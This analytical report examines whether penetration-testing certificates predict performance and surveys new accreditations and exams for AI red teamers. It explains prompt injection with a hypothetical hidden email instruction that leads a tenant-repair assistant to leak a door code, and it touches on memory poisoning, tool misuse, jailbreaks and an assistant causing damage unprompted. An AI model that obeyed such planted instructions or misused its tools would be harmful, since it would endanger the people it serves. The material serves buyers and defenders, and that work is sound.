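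The boundary is a little awkward because OffSec doesn't require candidates to switch off Google's AI Overview, which answers search queries with text written by a language model. A candidate may not ask Gemini how to exploit an old version of a web server, but may type the same question into Google and read the AI Overview's answer. OffSec distinguishes between tools that people converse with and tools that add AI to something else, and this distinction will probably become harder to maintain as more software includes an assistant.

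Enforcement may be harder still. OSCP candidates use their own computers and internet connections while a supervisor watches remotely. An agent on a second computer could suggest commands for the candidate to type, and the written report would offer little protection because an AI could help write that too. CREST's exams are better protected against this. Candidates for the Registered exam hand in their phones at a test centre and work on a machine with no internet access. CREST's move to test centres made the exam less like real work, but it may turn out to be why a pass still shows what the candidate can do unaided.

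Some exam bodies disagree about whether to test unaided work. CyberDefenders' *Exam rules and conduct* bans chatbots, as OffSec does. TCM Security's *AI Tools and Certification Exams* permits them if candidates disclose where, why and how they used them, and show their own understanding. TCM Security reasons that professionals now use these tools every day, so a ban would make the exam less like the job. Its rule depends on examiners being able to tell whether a candidate used AI for help or had it do the work. In its example, a candidate asks Claude to pick out suspicious logins and then checks the answer against other records, but a candidate who let the AI do everything could describe the same checks.

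Both sides have good arguments, but the case for banning AI seems stronger for an entry-level practical exam like the OSCP. If a novice with an agent can solve the machines, nearly everyone will pass an exam that allows agents, and employers will learn nothing about a candidate from a pass. Employers also need someone who can recognise the agent's false alarms, and the OSCP at least tests the understanding this requires. An exam that allowed AI would need harder tasks, perhaps giving candidates an agent's report on a network and asking which findings are wrong and what the agent missed.

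Examiners could also pay more attention to how candidates reach an answer. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) tested six leading models on 240 hacking challenges and used AI judges to examine the record of each attempt, because a captured flag does not show how the agent got it. OffSec could similarly check a candidate's commands and their timing against the report. This might catch people who type a flawless sequence of commands, though a patient cheat could add some mistakes.

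## Do credentials predict how much a human tester finds?

Nobody seems to have published a proper test of whether certified penetration testers find more flaws than uncertified ones. A few studies gave the same target to people with different credentials or experience, but most were small and designed to answer other questions. They give some reason to think that a hands-on certificate rules out very weak testers, but much less reason to think that it identifies the best ones.

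### Thirty developers and seven flaws

For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. The researchers counted the real and false vulnerabilities each developer reported. Nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective.

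Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, a statistically significant correlation. Some of their apparent skill may therefore have been a willingness to flag anything suspicious. Such people would rank highly in a study that counted only real flaws, but their clients would have to sort through the false alarms.

The participants were developers reading code, which is a different job from attacking a running system, and the finding is about experience rather than certificates. The study could also have missed a small benefit from experience, because with thirty people a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

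A larger survey suggests the same. Dark Reading's *Study: Most Application Developers Don't Know Security, But Can Learn* (2013) reports that the security firm Denim Group gave about 600 developers a 15-question quiz on secure coding. The average score was 59%, and developers with more than seven years' experience did no better than the rest. But the quiz tested knowledge, and nobody checked whether the high scorers could find flaws.

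### Ten certified testers on one network

The most useful data come from an experiment, first posted in December 2025, in which the AI agent ARTEMIS competed with professionals. Lin et al. paid ten testers $2,000 each to attack a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They had four days of access and worked for up to ten hours. The published version lists each tester's results and self-reported certificates.

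Each valid finding earned 1 point for a minor observation and up to 8 for a critical flaw, plus points for how hard it was to detect and exploit. There was a small deduction if the tester confirmed a flaw without exploiting it. For example, tester 7 used a default password to take control of a device and earned 14 points: 8 for severity, 3 for detection and 3 for exploitation. Tester 7 also found a remote-desktop service with no password but did not exploit it, and earned 2.4 points.

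| Tester | Certificates | Holds the OSCP? | Valid findings | Severity points | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Yes | 13 | 44 | 111.4 |
| 2 | 5 | No | 8 | 45 | 90.0 |
| 4 | 7 | No | 13 | 64 | 85.8 |
| 5 | 3 | Yes | 7 | 41 | 68.4 |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | 7 | 39 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1 | No | 4 | 29 | 53.0 |
| 9 | 2 | No | 5 | 24 | 48.0 |
| 10 | 1 | No | 6 | 26 | 39.0 |
| 6 | 1 | Yes | 3 | 18 | 26.4 |
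| 7 | 2 | Yes | 3 | 13 | 25.4 |

The OSCP made no visible difference. The five holders averaged 59 points and 6.6 valid findings, while the other five testers averaged 63 points and 7.2. OSCP holders came first, fourth and fifth, but also took the last two places. The other five all held some other security certificate, so the results don't show how certified testers compare with uncertified ones.

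The number of certificates tracked the results much better. The four people with three or more certificates took the top four places, and would have on severity points alone. The rank correlation between the number of certificates and the total score is about 0.73, where 1 means the two orders match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

This is weak evidence that certificates predict scores. Lin et al. did not compare the two, and they say their sample was too small for hypothesis tests with adequate statistical power. The 0.73 comes from looking through their tables afterwards, and it is easy to find a pattern in ten people that way. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The testers' own ratings of their hacking skill, given before the experiment, have a rank correlation of 0.58 with their scores. With ten people, we cannot tell whether counting certificates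 predicts scores any better than asking testers how good they are.

Even if the pattern is real, the certificates may not be the cause. People who collect eight certificates probably enjoy hacking, practise a lot and have an employer who pays for exams. Tester 1, whose eight certificates were all from OffSec, had also done a lot of reconnaissance before the experiment formally began. A public record of discoveries did not reliably predict performance either. Tester 9, who runs a penetration-testing firm and has found critical flaws in software with at least half a million users, came seventh.

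The ranking also depends on the scoring. Testers 1 and 4 each had 13 valid findings, but tester 1 earned three times as many points for difficulty because tester 4 mostly reported outdated software without exploiting it. The researchers deliberately rewarded difficult attacks more than an ordinary client would. A client who wanted a list of things to patch might have preferred tester 4.

The researchers cite other evidence that certificates reliably indicate competence: surveys in which 97% of IT decision-makers said that certified staff added value, and figures on OSCP holders' salaries. The surveys show that employers believe in certificates. But employers have the same trouble as clients in seeing what a tester missed, so their belief is weak evidence that certified testers find more.

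### Smaller comparisons

*XBOW Now Matches the Capabilities of a Top Human Pentester* reports a similar experiment by XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing. XBOW hired five testers of different job grades and gave them 40 hours to solve 104 web hacking challenges written for the experiment. The principal tester, who had over 20 years' experience, solved 85%, and a "staff" tester, the next grade down, solved 59%.

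Job grades may predict results better than certificates do, because the employer who awards them has watched the person work. But the comparison included only one principal and one staff tester, so the gap between their scores may reflect individual differences rather than grade. XBOW was also advertising a product that matched the principal's score, so it had a reason to want that score to be high. Each challenge, like an exam machine, was also known to contain a way in.

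Another experiment included people who claimed no certificate. In *Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing*, a security researcher built a login form with two serious flaws that automated tools would miss, then hired seven freelancers from online marketplaces for between $20 and $400. Two claimed to hold the OSCP, and each found one of the flaws, although one of them misdiagnosed it. The other five found neither. Two of those five claimed to be Certified Ethical Hackers (CEH), and another had taken the CEH course. One of the two who claimed the CEH also ran a malicious script that the researcher had planted.

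If the two successes had fallen at random among the seven freelancers, the chance that both went to the two who claimed to hold the OSCP would have been 1 in 21. This is suggestive, but the sample is small and nobody verified the certificates. One of the two successful testers also charged $400, four times as much as anyone else, and did not have to write a report. All seven had overwhelmingly positive reviews from earlier customers, so their ratings would not have helped a buyer choose between them.

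Beginners can also find many vulnerabilities, so a long list of findings does not prove that an expert wrote it. In *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course* (2021), student teams tested a web application, and most of the students had little or no security experience before the course. Using exploratory penetration testing alone, the teams found 191 different vulnerabilities in total, at a median rate of about 2.5 an hour. No professionals tested the application for comparison, so certified testers might have found far more.

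*Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) compared hackers in an expert division with those in an open one, but did not count the flaws they found. It suggested that habits of thought, rather than experience, may determine which techniques people choose.

### Contests and bug bounties

Bug bounties, in which companies pay anyone who reports a valid flaw, produce far more data than these experiments. The number of flaws each hacker reports varies widely. On the platform studied in *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018), about 19% of the hackers had disclosed only one vulnerability, while a few had disclosed a great many.

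Those totals measure skill poorly, so they are a weak basis for judging certificates. Hackers choose their own targets and hours, so someone who reports one flaw a year may have spent only one evening looking. Companies also generally reward only the first report of a flaw (*Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs*, 2017), so a hacker who finds ten flaws, each a day after someone else reported it, may get no credit for any of them.

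*From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) found preliminary evidence that reviewers treat nearly identical reports slightly more favourably when they come from hackers with better reputations. If certificates help build a reputation, certified hackers might have more reports accepted without finding more vulnerabilities. The platforms publish their own reports about hackers, but *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023) says these appear to be marketing and are "not independently verified".

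Public audit contests avoid some of these problems because everyone examines the same code over the same period. *Shuttle* (2026) describes one that ended in November 2026, in which 896 researchers looked for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. The organisers confirmed 72 distinct flaws of medium or high severity. The paper's team entered an AI system that found 34 of them (47%), and only one competitor found more.

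This is nearly the study needed to answer the question. It has hundreds of testers, one target and a reasonably full list of the target's flaws, and lacks only the competitors' credentials. A contest platform could collect these with an optional question on the entry form, but smart contracts are a specialised field, so the results might not apply to an ordinary company network.

### Why there is so little evidence

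Clients who have just paid for a penetration test have little reason to buy the same test from another firm, but some do. AppSec Labs, a testing company, describes finding flaws that could have let an attacker take over the administrator's account in a system where the previous company had reported only minor problems. Firms are unlikely to write about repeat tests that found nothing new, so such accounts cannot show how often testers miss serious flaws. Nobody seems to have published a controlled study in which several firms tested the same system.

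The closest evidence compares software rather than human testers. Aikido, which sells AI penetration testing, published results from an evaluation in which its product and XBOW's tested the same applications. The two products shared 3 of 49 findings on one application and 4 of 31 on another. If human firms' findings overlap as little, a client who changes provider would get a mostly new list each time, regardless of which firm was better.

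Clients keep their test reports secret for good reasons, so researchers can rarely compare them. The NCSC could compare reports from CHECK, where every tester is qualified.

The true number of flaws in a real system is also unknown. The ten people in the university experiment found 49 different vulnerabilities between them, most of which were found by only one or two people. The best testers found 13 each, at most 27% of the known flaws, and the weakest found 3 each, at most 6%. Their real detection rates were presumably lower, because the network must have contained flaws that nobody found.

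The overlap between two testers' findings gives a rough estimate of the total number of flaws. Suppose one tester finds ten flaws, another finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second tester found 40% of the first one's flaws, which suggests that the second tester's eight flaws are about 40% of the total, or about 20 flaws in all. But if both testers tend to find the same easy flaws, the overlap is larger than chance would produce and the estimate is too low. Planting known flaws, as in the study of payment card scanners, avoids this problem.

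Most studies also include few uncertified people. All ten testers on the university network held a certificate, so the experiment could not show whether having one makes a difference. Researchers who recruit through professional contacts will usually get a group like this, because employers have already turned away many people who could not pass an exam.

Statisticians call this restriction of range, and it affects exam scores as well as certificates. Suppose exam scores have a correlation of 0.5 with detection rates among everyone who wants to be a penetration tester, but a study recruits only working testers, whose scores vary half as much. If *r* is the original correlation and *u* is the fraction of the spread that remains, the expected correlation in the study is *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²). With both at 0.5, this is about 0.28, so the study would understate how well the exam predicts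 detection rates among everyone who wants the job.

A single short test is also a noisy measure of skill. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), which compared testing techniques on one application, reproduces a student assignment with a warning that professionals constantly work for more than three hours without finding anything. A good tester can therefore find little in a short test, which hides part of any real difference between groups.

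Few researchers have studied whether credentials predict how much a human tester finds. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) notes that there is little empirical research on how penetration testers work. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020) lists the OSCP, the CEH and several other exams, and reports no known scientific study of the properties of any of them.

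A good study is possible, however. In the Tularosa Study, described in *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021), professional red teamers spent two days attacking identical copies of a simulated network. According to *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021), 130 people took part. The study tested how decoys affect attackers, but the same design, with planted flaws and a mix of certified and uncertified testers, would show whether credentials predict how much a tester finds.

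### What a ten-point advantage would mean for a buyer

Suppose, using invented numbers, that certified testers find 60% of the flaws in a system on average and uncertified testers find 50%. Suppose also that detection rates in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. About two-thirds of certified testers would then find between 40% and 80% of the flaws.

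A hospital picks one certified tester at random, and a similar hospital picks one uncertified tester at random. The certified tester's detection rate is higher by an average of 60 − 50 = 10 points. The standard deviation of the difference is √(20² + 20²), or about 28.3 points, so the average difference is 0.35 standard deviations above zero. Assuming a normal distribution, the certified tester does better 64% of the time and the uncertified tester 36% of the time.

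If each hospital's system has 20 flaws, the certified tester finds 12 on average and the uncertified one finds 10. Two extra flaws may be worth paying for, especially if one of them exposes patients' records. But 31% of certified testers would find fewer flaws than the average uncertified one. If the two groups are equally large, the certificate in this example has a correlation of only about 0.24 with the detection rate and accounts for about 6% of the variation between testers.

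The certificate does more to protect the hospital from a very poor test. About 16% of uncertified testers would find less than 30% of the flaws, compared with 7% of certified ones. A buyer who mainly fears hiring a very poor tester should value the certificate more than they would based on the 64% alone.

A certificate is also more useful to someone who buys many tests. If one government department hires 25 certified testers for similar systems and another hires 25 uncertified ones, the certified group will have the higher average about 96% of the time. A scheme owner can therefore reasonably require a certificate even though it gives a single client very little information.

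The hospital might get more from paying for a second tester. Two uncertified testers who each find half the flaws, and whose misses are unrelated, would find 75% between them, compared with 60% for one certified tester. In practice some flaws are hard for everyone, so the gain would be smaller. On XBOW's challenges, all five testers together solved only about three more challenges than the principal tester alone. On the university network, where testers' lists overlapped little, a second person would have added much more.

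These numbers are also why the existing studies settle so little. A study would need about 64 testers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference at the usual significance level. With five in each, as in the OSCP comparison above, the chance is about 10%. The Tularosa Study had roughly the right number of people. At the $2,000 each that the university's testers received, 128 participants would cost $256,000. That is a lot for a university laboratory, but the certification industry could afford it.

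### Screening, ranking and improving

People who say certificates work may mean that certificates keep out incompetent testers, show which competent testers are better, or make testers better at the job.

The claim that certificates keep out the incompetent has the most support, though much of it is indirect. Someone who cannot break into a machine is very unlikely to pass the OSCP without cheating. All ten certified testers on the university network found at least one critical flaw, and the only freelancers to find anything important claimed to hold the OSCP. Without a comparison group of uncertified professionals, we do not know how many incompetent people the exams exclude, or how many good testers.

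This support does not extend to every certificate. *Experiences and Lessons Learned* describes the CEH as a mostly informational exam, and the freelancers who claimed to hold it found neither flaw. Cradduck's account of scanner output in CHECK reports also suggests that screening testers for skill does not guarantee good work.

The evidence for using certificates to rank competent testers is much weaker. On the university network, OSCP holders placed anywhere from first to last. The number of certificates a tester held was a better predictor, but the evidence for that is a single pattern among ten people. In the code review, developers with more years of experience did not reliably do better either. OffSec and CREST also know whether a candidate barely passed or got nearly everything right, which might be useful to clients, but the certificate doesn't show it. Only the exam bodies have the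 data to check whether high scorers go on to find more.

No study here tests whether earning a certificate makes someone a better tester. Preparing for one plausibly does, since candidates for a practical exam spend months breaking into practice machines. Denim Group concluded that training helped developers, but it measured this with a quiz. Requiring a certificate might also make testers more careful, because they could lose their status for bad work.

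Comparing people with and without a certificate cannot settle this question, because the keenest testers may be the ones who take the exam. A scheme owner could test it by offering free training and an exam place to 130 applicants, randomly choosing half to start immediately, and having all 130 attack the same system before the other half start.

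## Which accreditations and certificates exist for AI red teamers?

CREST launched two AI accreditations with easily confused names for testing companies in the summer of 2026. AI-Enabled Penetration Testing, launched in July, covers how a company uses AI in its ordinary penetration tests. Security Testing of AI, launched in August, covers whether a company can test systems built on generative AI, such as chatbots and AI agents. A buyer looking for AI red teamers needs the August scheme. Individual testers can also take several new exams in attacking AI. Nobody seems to have published evidence that any of these credentials predicts how much a tester finds.

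### Companies that use AI in their tests

A tester working for a chain of dentists copies a server's settings, including a password, into a public chatbot and asks it to find weaknesses. The chatbot suggests five, two of which do not exist, and the tester reports all five. The password is now in another company's records, and the dentists' IT staff will waste a day on the false alarms.

CREST's July scheme addresses this sort of carelessness with two additions to its existing standards (Simpson, 2026). Domain 7 of the company-wide requirements covers how a company governs, supervises and discloses its use of AI, and Annex B of the penetration-testing standard covers AI use during tests. Companies can skip both and keep their ordinary accreditation.

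The scheme concerns most testing companies, because most now use AI. CREST surveyed 26 companies whose tests imitate particular attackers, with a focus on financial services. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 81% used AI beyond experimentation, most often for reports and assessment. The survey also found that 92% thought testers needed the client's explicit approval to send client information to an outside AI service, and 62% thought they needed it to let an AI carry out attacks autonomously. None of the eleven regulated providers that answered a question about autonomy allowed it.

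Human approval can also make a test less realistic. If a bank's testers wait ten minutes for permission before each step, the bank's defenders get more time to react than a criminal with an AI agent would give them. CREST recommends that testers document such changes and consider how they affect the conclusions.

CREST opened applications before it had accredited anyone because it wanted to launch as soon as it could, its chief executive Nick Benson told Infosecurity Magazine. It took about five weeks to approve ten companies, reaching that number by early September. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists them as Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass. More than 50 members had started the process by the launch, which may explain some of the speed,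 but the pace also suggests that CREST mainly reviews policies.

In *What CREST's New Accreditation Means for Cybersecurity*, Kucinic gives buyers better questions to ask than whether a company uses AI. They can ask what client information testers may give to an AI, where the AI processes it, whether anyone trains models on it, and who checks the AI's results before they go into the report. Kucinic is a vice-president at Packetlabs, one of the ten companies, and was partly advertising its service, but a client could ask any testing company these questions.

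CREST also has an AI Charter, which it describes as a voluntary commitment to support its principles on AI. More than 100 organisations have signed it. Signing is a much weaker signal than the July accreditation, because CREST can discipline an accredited company that breaks the requirements. Packetlabs displays a "CREST AI Signatory" badge on its website, which a hurried buyer could easily mistake for an accreditation.

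### Companies that test AI systems

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts text into a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. For example, a housing association might give its tenants an AI assistant for repairs that reads their emails, looks up tenancy agreements, remembers earlier conversations and books contractors through the association's scheduling software. An attacker could send an email containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to reply with the code for the building's front door. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the code.

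Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one stream of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to respect the labels, but the model may still obey an instruction in the wrong part. An attacker can type the instruction into a chat. If the attacker instead leaves it in an email, file or web page for the model to read later, testers call the attack indirect prompt injection.

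The damage the hidden line can do depends on the rest of the system. It is harmless if the assistant has no access to door codes, and much worse if the assistant can also unlock the door. CREST's August standard therefore covers much more than the model. Its scope includes the application, prompts and system instructions, retrieval, data sources, memory, tools, the software that connects them, and later systems that the AI's output affects (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*).

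On the housing association's system, a tester with this scope could, for example, plant instructions in a document that the assistant retrieves whenever somebody mentions damp. She could also tell the assistant something false and check whether the falsehood carries over into another tenant's conversation, or ask it to book £5,000 of work on a building where she does not live. If the scheduling software accepts the booking without checking who asked for it, the association needs to repair that software, however well the model behaves.

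Finding that last flaw takes ordinary security skills. OWASP's *AI security testing* also includes conventional penetration testing among its three strategies for testing an AI system's security. The other two are checking that the model still performs as specified, in case someone has tampered with it, and attacking the model itself. CREST therefore requires applicants to hold its penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* notes that applicants need not already be CREST members.

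The prerequisite makes it harder for some skilled AI testers to join the scheme. A small group of machine-learning researchers might be superb at breaking models but never test networks, so they would have to build a general penetration-testing business or team up with one. The requirement probably makes sense for the housing association, since a specialist in jailbreaks (wordings that get a model to break its own rules) could easily miss the scheduling flaw. It makes less sense for a buyer who wants only the model tested.

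CREST assesses applicants on their technical expertise, the competence of their testers, their methods, governance, quality controls and tools, and how they identify risks specific to AI. According to IoT Insider, providers must also produce evidence supporting their testing conclusions. This requirement could be valuable if CREST applies it strictly, because a screenshot of one strange chatbot answer does not show how often the chatbot would repeat it.

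CREST's announcements do not mention a practical test in which applicants attack an AI system. Benson said that offering AI testing and being able to deliver it "are two different things", and that providers can now "demonstrate their technical capabilities through independent assessment". That assessment could include a practical test, or assessors could just read the company's methods, staff records and sample reports, as they do for ordinary penetration testing. A document review seems more likely, because CREST would have had good reason to advertise a practical test. Until CREST describes one, buyers should treat the accreditation as a review of documents.

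By 11 November 2026, CREST had accredited four companies under the August scheme. *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade* (Salivio, 2026) lists them as Capture The Bug (founded in New Zealand), Cyberis Reply and CyberLab (both UK), and Swarmnetics (Singapore). CREST took eleven weeks to accredit these four, compared with five weeks to accredit ten under the July scheme. The August requirements may be harder to meet, or fewer companies may have applied.

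None of these four companies was among the July scheme's first ten. Packetlabs sells tests of AI systems, but the July accreditation it holds covers a different service. Kucinic explains the difference between the services clearly but does not mention that CREST accredits the testing of AI systems separately. A client could therefore believe that CREST had assessed Packetlabs for both services.

The list is still so short that buyers can't infer much about a company's skill from its absence. Sentrium, for instance, has said it intends to apply. CREST also plans AI requirements for incident response, threat intelligence and other services, so buyers will soon have to distinguish between more accreditations with similar names.

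### Exams in attacking AI

At least four established certification bodies offer or are preparing an exam for individual AI red teamers. The details below come from these bodies' own websites.

| Certificate | Availability | Time allowed | Practical tasks | Report | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSec AI Red Teamer (OSAI) | Since July 2026 | 24 hours, then 24 more for the report | Attack a simulated company network of ten machines | Required | OSAI never expires; OSAI+ lasts three years |
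| Hack The Box Certified Offensive AI Expert (COAE) | Since April 2026 | 7 days | Assess a simulated corporate AI system | Required | Not stated |
| GIAC AI Penetration Tester (GAIPT) | General sale from 9 February 2027 | Not stated | Attack AI systems on virtual machines | None mentioned | Renewable |
| EC-Council Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP) | Beta exam | 6 hours | 70 questions, some of them practical | None mentioned | Not stated |

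OffSec has published the most detail. In the OSAI exam, two routes lead into a company's network, each through three machines, and both end at the domain controller, the server that manages accounts. Candidates can reach another machine, which has an AI weakness, from either route. The remaining two machines have no deliberate weakness and carry no points. The OffSec (2026) course syllabus covers generative AI applications, agents, machine-learning pipelines and the infrastructure they run on.

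A machine with an AI weakness is worth 15 points, one with a traditional weakness is worth 10, and the domain controller is worth 5. Since the total is 100, five of the eight scored machines must have AI weaknesses. The pass mark is 75. Candidates have to break into at least four of the five AI machines to pass, because the domain controller, both traditional machines and three AI machines add up to only 70 points. They also need points from both routes, because one route and the extra machine add up to at most 65.

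The two secure machines partly fix a weakness of the older hacking exams, in which every target can be broken into. But OffSec tells candidates in advance that two machines are secure, and gives no points for a good explanation of why one appears secure, which a paying client would want.

For the OSAI, OffSec makes an exception to its ban on chatbots and strongly encourages candidates to use AI at every stage. It warns that those who do not will probably find the exam extremely challenging. A pass therefore shows what a candidate and an AI can do together, but not how much each contributed.

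The AI's share will probably grow. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the hardest cyber range the UK's AI Security Institute has built so far. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks, much like the one in the OSAI exam. Nobody seems to have published results for an AI agent taking the OSAI.

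Hack The Box's COAE gives candidates the most time, a week. According to Hack The Box's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026), its topics include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from, and attacks on language models and the applications around them. Hack The Box's *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)* states that candidates must also write a commercial-quality report. A week is closer than a day to the length of a paid job, but it also gives candidates more time to get help from somebody else, and neither announcement mentions supervision.

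Outsiders know little about the COAE's tasks. Billieres, who wrote about preparing for the exam, doesn't describe its scenarios, to comply with Hack The Box's rules. This secrecy protects the exam from the sort of leak CREST suffered in 2020, but it prevents buyers from judging whether the tasks resemble the system they want tested.

GIAC, a certification body linked to the training company SANS, currently sells the GAIPT only with a course. The exam will cover prompt injection, retrieval systems, agents and the infrastructure around them. Some of the objectives are modest, such as to "be familiar with common alignment issues", meaning ways in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intended. Familiarity with these issues does not show that a candidate can find them in a client's product, though the hands-on tasks may require more than the objectives do. Holders of GIAC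 certificates renew them by earning 36 continuing-education credits or retaking the exam, according to SANS's *SEC536*.

GIAC has another exam with a confusingly similar name, the GIAC Offensive AI Analyst (GOAA), which covers using AI for offensive tasks such as writing phishing emails, making deepfakes and finding flaws in ordinary software. Somebody could pass it without knowing how to test the housing association's assistant. As with CREST's two schemes, a buyer who sees "AI" in a certificate's name should ask whether the holder learned to attack with AI or to attack AI systems.

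EC-Council, which also runs the CEH, opens its new *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)* exam to people who have two years' security experience or have taken an official EC-Council course. The exam has several versions, and EC-Council sets each version's pass mark between 60% and 85% depending on how hard the questions are. If all 70 questions count equally, one candidate could pass with 42 correct answers while another, with an easier version, needed 60. Adjusting for difficulty is fairer to candidates, but it means employers can't judge them by raw scores alone.

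Smaller providers offer narrower exams. According to a candidate who blogs as Breach Tactics, the C-AI/MLPen gives people four hours to extract a secret key from each of eight AI models, or half an hour per model. Getting a chatbot to reveal a secret is part of a red teamer's job, but the exam is a weaker test of whether someone could trace an attack from an email through an AI assistant's memory to scheduling software.

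These certificates also differ in how long they last. The AIRTP+, from Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming*, expires after one year. OffSec awards two certificates for the OSAI exam, as it does for the OSCP, and one of them, the plain OSAI, is valid for life. A short validity period seems right for AI testers, because many of the products they test did not exist two years ago and the attacks change with each generation of models. The first OSAI exams took place no earlier than 15 July 2026, according to OffSec, so lifetime validity makes no difference yet, but by 2030 buyers will need to ask when a certificate was awarded.

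### A checklist for buyers

Buyers can also question a testing company directly, using OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, a guide to choosing testing services and automated tools. Nobody certifies vendors against the criteria, so a vendor that claims to meet them is assessing itself.

Many buyers cannot tell whether a vendor can test how an AI system behaves in practice or will only run a packaged set of jailbreak prompts, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026). The guide addresses this problem, which buyers of penetration tests will recognise from vendors who pass off a scanner's output as a penetration test.

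According to OWASP, good vendors test systems with long conversations as well as single prompts, write attacks for the client's own product, have people verify serious findings, and explain what each failure would mean for the business. OWASP tells buyers to be wary of a vendor that passes off a stock library of jailbreaks as its own work, promises complete coverage or one-click testing, or looks only at what the model writes and ignores its actions.

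The criteria are stricter for vendors that test systems that can take actions. A chatbot that answers questions about holiday allowance needs tests for false answers and leaked personal data. The housing association's assistant can book work, so the vendor should also try to make it use tools it should not use, plant instructions in its memory, and check whether a tenant can get it to do something only a manager may do.

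Reproducibility matters more for AI than for most software, because a model can respond differently to the same text each time. If an attack works on 5% of attempts, a tester who tries it once will probably miss it and may record the system as safe. Assuming the attempts are independent, a tester who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing it work at least once, and one who tries 60 times has a 95% chance. A criminal can try thousands of times. A useful report therefore includes how many times the tester ran each attack and how often it worked. According to Help Net Security, the guide also calls for logs that allow someone to replay a multi-step attack exactly.

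OWASP recommends transparent measures such as the jailbreak success rate, the share of attempts that get past a model's rules. This is better than an unexplained score out of 100, but the rate depends on the attacks as well as the system. One vendor might try 500 old prompts from the internet on a chatbot and succeed with 5 of them, a rate of 1%. Another might write 50 prompts for the same chatbot and succeed with 10, a rate of 20%. The first result looks more reassuring, although the second vendor found twice as many prompts that worked.

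The checklist's main limitation is that vendors can read it too, and a salesperson could learn the right answers about memory and tool calls in a morning. Some criteria also require expertise to apply, since a buyer who has never seen a jailbreak library will struggle to tell whether a finding is new. Buyers will learn most by asking for evidence that is hard to fake, such as an anonymised report showing how often each attack worked.

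### Do any of these predict what a tester will find?

No scheme owner seems to have compared approved and unapproved testers on the same AI system, which is unsurprising given how new the schemes are. CREST's August scheme had accredited four companies by November, far too few for a useful study.

Most of what the scheme owners have published concerns demand, which does not show whether approved companies test well. When CREST launched the July scheme, it reported that 85% of providers expected clients to ask for more openness about AI. When CREST launched the August scheme, the technical director of Sentrium predicted that the scheme would "reward credible providers". Sentrium plans to apply, so it presumably expects to benefit. The UK government saw a need for better assurance before CREST announced either scheme, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party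 AI assurance roadmap* (2025) explores ways to support a high-quality market.

GIAC comes closest to publishing technical evidence about an exam, but that exam, the GOAA, covers using AI in attacks. GIAC used a psychometric study to set the pass mark at 67% for the exam, which has 56 questions and lasts two hours. In such a study, experts typically judge how a barely competent candidate would do on each question. This makes the pass mark less arbitrary, but it does not show that people who pass do better work.

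Hack The Box has cited a skills gap as a reason for its certificate. In an AI red-teaming contest that it ran with the bug-bounty company HackerOne, fewer than half of the registrants completed even one challenge, SecurityBrief US reports. This may not reflect a lack of skill, because people often register for free online contests and never take part. It would be more informative to know how many tried a challenge and failed, and whether holders of any certificate did better.

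Without such evidence, buyers have to judge each certificate by what its exam requires. Someone who passes the OSAI exam without cheating has broken into at least four machines through AI weaknesses, with an AI's help. This should exclude people who have only read about prompt injection. Like an OSCP pass, an OSAI pass does not show what share of a system's weaknesses the holder would find.

### Testing products and testing for dangerous capabilities

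People also use "AI red teaming" to mean testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to hack a power company or help someone make a biological weapon. Despite the shared name, this overlaps only partly with the security testing of AI products.

A tester of the housing association's assistant looks for ways to make it misbehave, whereas on the AI Security Institute's cyber range the AI is the attacker and the testers measure how far it gets. A model could do well in one test and badly in the other. For instance, a weak model that obeys every hidden instruction is a poor choice for the housing association but no threat to a power company.

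CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar point about tools. A tool that uses prompt injection to make an office assistant email out confidential information does not fully represent the risk that the assistant destroys digital infrastructure on its own, which can happen without a malicious outsider and even when the user means well. A company that has commissioned only the first kind of test should not conclude that its assistant is safe when nobody is attacking it.

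The overlap is greatest in tests of safeguards. Developers train many models to refuse dangerous requests, such as writing ransomware. Checking whether users can get around these refusals takes much the same skill with jailbreaks as testing a company's chatbot. Penetration testers also know how to build a realistic network for a hacking test, and can tell whether a model has found a real attack or merely described one convincingly.

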